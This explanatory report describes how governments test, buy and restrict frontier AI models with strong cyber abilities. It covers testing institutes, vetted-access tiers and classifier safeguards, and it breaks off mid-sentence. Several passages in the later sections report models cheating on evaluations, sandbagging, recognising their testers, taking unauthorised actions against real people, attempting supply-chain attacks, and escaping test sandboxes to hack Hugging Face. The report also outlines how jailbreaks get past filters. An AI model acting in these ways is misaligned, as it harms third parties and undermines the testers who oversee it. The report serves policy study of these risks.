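# How governments get access to frontier AI models, and the missing rules for deploying dual-use AI

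## Why governments want access to frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Private companies build nearly all of them. Governments want access because the same model can write software, analyse documents and help plan operations, which makes it useful to armies and intelligence services. They also want access because some models can now find and attack weaknesses in the computer networks a country depends on. Officials therefore test the most capable models before public release and buy them for government work. In 2026 the US government also began to decide who else may have them. Few laws deal with any of this directly. Most of it rests on voluntary agreements, contracts and export-control powers written for other goods.

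The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank critical of the Trump administration, calls the frontier "a moving relative benchmark" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It counts a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. The Center considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders, and says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China also develop frontier models.

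### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's help, and can train it further. Most developers of frontier models keep the weights to themselves and sell the use of the model as a service. A customer's software sends a request over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back a reply. The developer can monitor the requests, filter the replies, replace the model with a newer version or close the customer's account.

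Customers can also buy this service through a cloud provider. Anthropic, for example, offered its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected users through its own interface and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The customer still does not hold the weights, and the cloud provider can cut off the service, as can the developer.

Events in June 2026 showed how much control this leaves with the developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and announced on 12 June that it had to suspend access for every customer to comply with a US government directive, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The suspension did not require customers to return anything.

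A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, received a later version of Mythos Preview after its first round of tests and found it better at simulated cyberattacks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A government that relied on the first round alone would have underestimated the later version's cyber capability.

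Military and intelligence agencies handle secret information, so they want models on classified networks, which are not connected to the public internet. The developer's staff may be unable to see what users ask there. Who installs updates and who can withdraw the model depend on the contract and on who controls the machines.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up control of it, because anyone can download the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. US government testers have assessed it, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but neither they nor Z.ai can recall downloaded copies. Users can also run such a model without the safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) that a developer would apply to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. A ministry that fears losing its service has good reason to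 want weights on its own machines, but it may dislike that everyone else can have them too.

### Finding a software flaw: a dual-use ability

A technology is dual-use if it serves both protective or civilian purposes and harmful or military ones. The example that drove policy in 2026 is the search for software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something its developers did not intend. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. The search is dual-use because someone has to find a vulnerability before anyone can repair or exploit it.

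*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can report which stretches have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of each reported stretch was within the expected range, but it did not check the start. An outsider could send a false report with a start some two billion positions away and make the arithmetic overflow, so that two contradictory conditions both tested as true. The program then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed the machine.

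A description of a flaw that shows a maintainer which check to add also shows an attacker what to send. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, and they can exploit it on every machine whose owner has not yet installed the update. The harm a flaw causes therefore depends a good deal on who learns of it first and how long the others take to catch up.

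Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to patch or exploit software flaws. Both abilities emerged from general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the gains that helped the model patch flaws also helped it exploit them. But the two skills can advance at different paces. A month earlier, Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The available models therefore favoured defenders for a while, and the loss of that gap alarmed the company.

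### What "access" means, and who wants it

Officials and companies use "access" to mean testing a model, using it, or deciding who else may have it. A government can have any one of these without the others. For example, it might test a model it never uses, buy one it has never tested with the safeguards removed, or restrict one it has neither tested nor bought.

AISI tests AI models for Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests them for the United States. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more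 than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It uses the results to help governments prepare, and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses.

The longer name in that NIST page's title is recent. On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now CAISSI, but the May 2026 agreements use the older name.

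The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, has an interest in both testing frontier models and using them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asked developers to show new models to the government before release. It divided the testing among several security bodies, including the NSA, although CAISI might have expected the central role. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. If so, the agency has a stake in the same ability it is supposed to assess as a danger. The intelligence services gained further influence in October, when the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

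The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, is mainly a customer. It wants models for military work, including on classified systems, and OpenAI has signed a contract to supply models for those systems. The department's negotiations with Anthropic over similar work ended in a legal dispute.

The Commerce Department has become the main agency deciding who else may have a model. It administers export controls, which require a licence before certain goods or technologies go to foreigners, and on 12 June 2026 it applied them to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for these controls, is in the same department as CAISI, and the department expects the two to collaborate regularly. A developer that volunteers a model for testing is therefore showing it to colleagues of the officials who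 can restrict it. This could make restrictions better informed, but it could also make developers more careful about what they volunteer.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

These questions mostly interested specialists until 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

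Anthropic's reasons came from its own tests. Carlini and colleagues put the model in an isolated computing environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed at possible flaws, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. It found previously unknown flaws, or "zero-days", in every major operating system and every major web browser. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the one above. Engineers without formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

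Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws in tests than the previous model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws, all since repaired by Mozilla, in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. In several hundred attempts, it turned them into working exploits twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In another test, they ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

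All these figures come from Anthropic, which built the model, and outsiders could check few of them at the time. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them so that it can later prove what it had found. It also hired outside experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

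AISI's results carry more weight because AISI had no product to promote. It began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI then ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

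The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some people also suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed finding flaws and writing exploits separately, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on exploits, with a wide margin of error (three to 13 months). *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University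 and the security company Bugcrowd. Mythos Preview was able to run arbitrary code using 21 of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine behind Google's Chrome. No other model could do so with any of the flaws under the same conditions.

The evidence that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at discovering flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that kind of spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI judged that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws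 by severity. This gives governments only modest reassurance, because attackers use exploits to turn known flaws into attacks.

The announcement had political effects within weeks. Anthropic was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as "a national security risk requiring urgent action", and the Center for American Progress regards it as the trigger for the June executive order. A private company had developed a capability of obvious military value and had chosen for itself who would get it first.

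Governments also could not count on one company's restraint for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. In February AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models beat that trend. On 22 May Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. Less than three weeks later Anthropic itself released Fable 5 to the public, with similar capabilities but stricter safeguards.

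As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The leading developers also have stronger, unreleased models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest public ones.

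## Testing agreements between developers and government institutes

AISI could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview because Anthropic had given it early access, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood recounts in *That Mythos moment*. Most government testing of unreleased models works like this. A developer signs an agreement with a testing institute, gives it access to a model, hears what the testers found and then decides for itself what to change.

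### Who signs

Britain started first, and its AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. In April AISI agreed with its new American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models.

The US institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each company's memorandum of understanding provided for access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they are not legally binding. By the end of 2024, the US and UK institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before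 deployment.

The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed the institute's name and emphasis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become CAISI. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he promised both that CAISI would uphold national security standards and that these standards would not limit innovators.

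In May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI did not name Meta or Nvidia, which the Center for American Progress also counts as frontier developers. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

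AISI works with most of the same companies. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and intended to inform governments about the risks and help developers secure their systems. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. It announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did. AISI's partnership covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand misuse.

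### What the institute receives

At a minimum, testers can use the model before its release as a customer would. This shows them what the public will get, but the model's safeguards can hide what it is able to do. If it refuses to write an exploit, the testers do not know whether it could have written one.

Testers therefore also want what developers call a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals. They can give it dangerous tasks to measure its full ability, and then attack the protected version to see how much of that ability an outsider could reach. In its announcement, NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it does not suggest that they must.

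Testers can do more if they know how the safeguards work. In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, and internal guidance on its policies. Testers who know which requests a filter should block can look for the ones that only just get through. OpenAI did not tie the testing to any one launch, and it did custom engineering to support it. Anthropic had both institutes test several successive versions of its safeguards, as it describes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

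CAISI's 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. This matters because some of the knowledge needed to judge a danger is secret. Anthropic values governments' expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which few companies can match.

NIST's announcements set no minimum testing period and do not mention any transfer of weights, so the developer controls both the model and the testing schedule. The executive order of June 2026 created a separate procedure under which the government may have a model for up to 30 days. In the same month, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also offered technical staff to work with the government's evaluators and a "significant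 compute allocation" for their tests. This could help a small institute, but its testers would then depend on staff and compute provided by the company whose product they are testing.

### What happens to the findings

The developer receives the results and can choose whether to act on them. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and according to Transformer, no one at the developers or in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

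A good test result does not protect a developer from restrictions. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute (Londoño, 2026), notes that Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5 with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe, but the government restricted it anyway.

The public sees only part of the results. AISI regularly publishes its findings. CAISI also published reports until June 2026, when Trump administration officials told it to pause publication while they implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter, Senator Budd urged two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

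CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in such models, although the AI Action Plan had directed it to study both. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Outsiders who want a government's view of an American model therefore rely mainly on AISI.

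### What the tests have changed

The clearest effects are on safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described what the two institutes had found in about a year of work. CyberScoop summarized the findings as previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the problems CAISI reported, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen its tools against misuse. The parties giving these accounts all benefit if the cooperation looks useful, but the companies did describe specific repairs. They could make those repairs quickly because they host their own models.

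AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had already decided against a general release, and AISI reported no change to the model as a result of its work. Instead, AISI told organisations to install security updates, control who can use their systems and keep thorough logs, and directed them to Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme.

The tests also gave little evidence about whether the first version of Mythos Preview could attack a power station or a factory. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an organisation with industrial control equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached that equipment.

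The institutes need no agreement to test an open-weight model, because they can download it. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published about three weeks after the model came out, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as capable in cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

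Two weeks later, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers had about a week for the assessment. On ExploitBench, the test based on 41 known flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Forkast, 2026).

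Kimi K3 also completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On average, it reached step 17, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts understate how far Kimi K3 was behind the US models.

More worryingly, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. The joint assessment came out four days before the planned release of the weights, and neither government had an agreement with Moonshot under which it could ask for a delay. Khanna's letter says that the weights were released in late July and that in August the model escaped from another tester's isolated environment and reached the open internet.

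These assessments still help governments that restrict American models, because they show how soon others will have similar abilities. In July 2026 AISI estimated that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### Why a test can miss a danger

A test measures one version of a model under one set of conditions. The developer can improve the model afterwards without a new release, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. An agreement that covers only "major new models", as the American memoranda of 2024 did, may not cover such updates.

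Time and computing power also limit what testers see. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, in each attempt at a simulated attack. Its performance was still improving at that limit. AISI later showed that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears and how fast frontier models seem to improve. An attacker with more money and time could therefore achieve more with the model than the testers did.

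Models can also distort their own results. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats, by getting the answer in a way the testers did not intend, may look more skilled than it is. Sandbagging is the opposite problem, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it.

A model could more easily sandbag if it could identify who was testing it. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to conceal from the agent where it was running. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI did not report that the agent behaved differently as a result, but the experiment weakens the assumption that a model cannot recognise a test.

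Testing can itself be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the intended target relies on. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Institutes need secure facilities as well as good testers to test such models realistically.

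### Money, staff and independence

CAISI has little money for this testing. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from another government fund. AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress and put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Both comparisons put AISI's budget at roughly $80–90 million a year.

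CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the center more influence and money.

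Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the June 2026 decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although its staff include some of the strongest technical experts in Washington. The documents that the two companies published with those models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. Some of CAISI's work is classified, so it may have found vulnerabilities that the documents don't list.

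AISI cannot block a release either. Its advantage comes partly from its government connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

### Proposals for stronger testing

The most modest proposal is to establish CAISI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do this, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June 2026. The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth can conflict with safety. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not oblige developers to hand over models or fix flaws.

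Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) discusses the classified process that the June executive order set up alongside CAISI's agreements. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. She wants the Department of War to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that get restricted models early.

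Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable. A harder problem is that these centres depend on government contracts, many of them from the Department of War, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors and would have little reason to favour a developer, but they might be slower to contradict the agency that pays them.

One argument for keeping testing voluntary is that AI changes quickly, and NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible for that reason. Developers also sometimes act on findings without being forced to, as the repairs of 2025 show. They may be more willing to show unfinished safeguards to an institute that cannot block their products.

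Londoño adds the political argument that a regulator that had to approve every model could fall under the influence of large companies or punish firms the government dislikes. He also criticizes the present system, calling it licensing in disguise because he expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests. He wants Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do. Anthropic, which has more at stake, also wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

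Congress could require testing without giving the testers a veto. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license independent auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. By July 2026 the draft had almost no chance of passing in that Congress because of a dispute over how far it should override state laws, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

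## Restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users

Testing can show that a model is good at cyberattacks, but the developer still has to decide who may use it. If the developer keeps the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, people who only want help with ordinary software can't use it either. In June 2026 Anthropic instead released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave the public Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and gave approved defenders Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer.

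Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. They too share the same underlying model and cost the same, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened, so people who never ask about security or biology probably lose little by using the public version.

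OpenAI also holds back some cyber abilities from the public version of its general model GPT-6 Astra, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But it trains separate models for security work, releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse them, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. OpenAI's vetted customers can therefore get a more skilled model, while Anthropic's get the public one with fewer restrictions.

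### How the safeguards work

Fable relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and replies during a conversation. If a classifier flags something as potentially harmful, it stops Fable from answering. In most applications, the request then goes to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also trains Fable to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

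Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A request to build a chain of exploits is clearly dangerous, but a request to find flaws in a program could come from its maintainer or from a thief. Anthropic blocks both kinds on Fable. It also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a filter, so with a wide margin they unlock something harmless, and an attacker needs a much better jailbreak to reach anything dangerous.

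Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users. After the government restricted the model in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. In August, Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology with an update that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This suggests that some of the original margin was unnecessary.

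A model may still refuse a request after system-level filters such as classifiers are switched off. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% without the system-level filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Removing only the filters therefore gives defenders almost no extra help with this kind of work.

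Outside testers have some evidence that strong safeguards work. In July the research group FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four frontier models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and estimated what this would cost an attacker. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The result is weak evidence about attackers with far more money, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

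### What a stricter filter costs

Developers do not make the filter as strict as possible because a stricter filter also blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose users send a million requests about cybersecurity, of which 1,000 are malicious and 999,000 are legitimate. Of the two hypothetical filters in the table, the looser one catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. The stricter one catches 99% but wrongly blocks 10%.

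| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests missed | 100 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,990 | 99,900 |
| Malicious share of all blocked requests | 8.3% | 1.0% |

The stricter filter stops 90 more malicious requests and blocks 89,910 more legitimate ones, or 999 for each extra malicious request. Legitimate requests are so much more common that even a small error rate among them blocks far more defenders than there are attackers.

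Suppose 500,000 of the legitimate requests come from vetted users, and the developer exempts those users from the stricter filter. The filter now wrongly blocks 49,900 requests instead of 99,900. But if thieves take over a few vetted accounts and send ten of the malicious requests through them, the number of malicious requests that get through roughly doubles, from ten to twenty. A vetting programme therefore has to protect its members' accounts as carefully as it checks their identities.

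The example treats every request alike, but real attackers and defenders would not. An attacker whose request fails can try again, and a jailbreak that works once may work many times. A blocked request may be a minor nuisance to a defender on an ordinary day but a serious problem during an attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI code. Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many other defenders were also facing high refusal rates.

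### Who qualifies, and who decides

Anthropic initially named eleven outside partners for Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). They came from more than fifteen countries.

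OpenAI planned for a much larger group from the start. In April it planned to open Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic followed in October with three tiers under its Cyber Verification Program, and said Glasswing members would move into the highest. The companies' help pages set out the rules in detail but do not give current membership totals.

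| Tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
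| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and research on vulnerabilities |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants have to show that they do this work professionally, for example with testers' certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. They must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but the longer reviews are running late because of high demand.

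Both companies also try to prevent the account thefts in the example above. At least every seven days, Anthropic makes members replace the keys that let their software use the model. From 15 December, even the lowest tier must stop using long-lived keys. OpenAI has required physical security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added further identity checks and monitoring, and opened the model only to some Daybreak Red customers.

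Approved users still face restrictions. OpenAI lets members test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them from passing their access on to customers. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier. It lets approved security firms use its models for clients, as long as the clients see only finished work and never prompt the models.

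The developers make most of these decisions alone. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying its products does not guarantee access. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier with the US government, which also has its own process for selecting trusted partners. But Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw members' access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

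Some grounds for refusal are political as well as technical. According to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A foreign defence contractor could therefore fail on both counts even if it only wanted to protect its own network. In these cases, Anthropic is making judgements about states that governments usually make when they license exports.

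The two companies' positions on individual access have partly reversed since April. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can now use Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest model for security. The same researcher could join OpenAI's Daybreak Blue but would get GPT-6.2 Astra only with standard safeguards, because OpenAI reserves reduced refusals on that model for Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. OpenAI offers individuals more on older models such as GPT-6 Sol.

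The restricted abilities also appear in other models. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% without safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber skills, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Anthropic now has to put safeguards and a vetting programme around its ordinary products too.

### Scoring jailbreaks

A public version with safeguards is only as restricted as its safeguards are hard to bypass. Someone will find jailbreaks, so developers and governments need a way to tell a minor one from an emergency. In June they had no agreed method. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began to draft one, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

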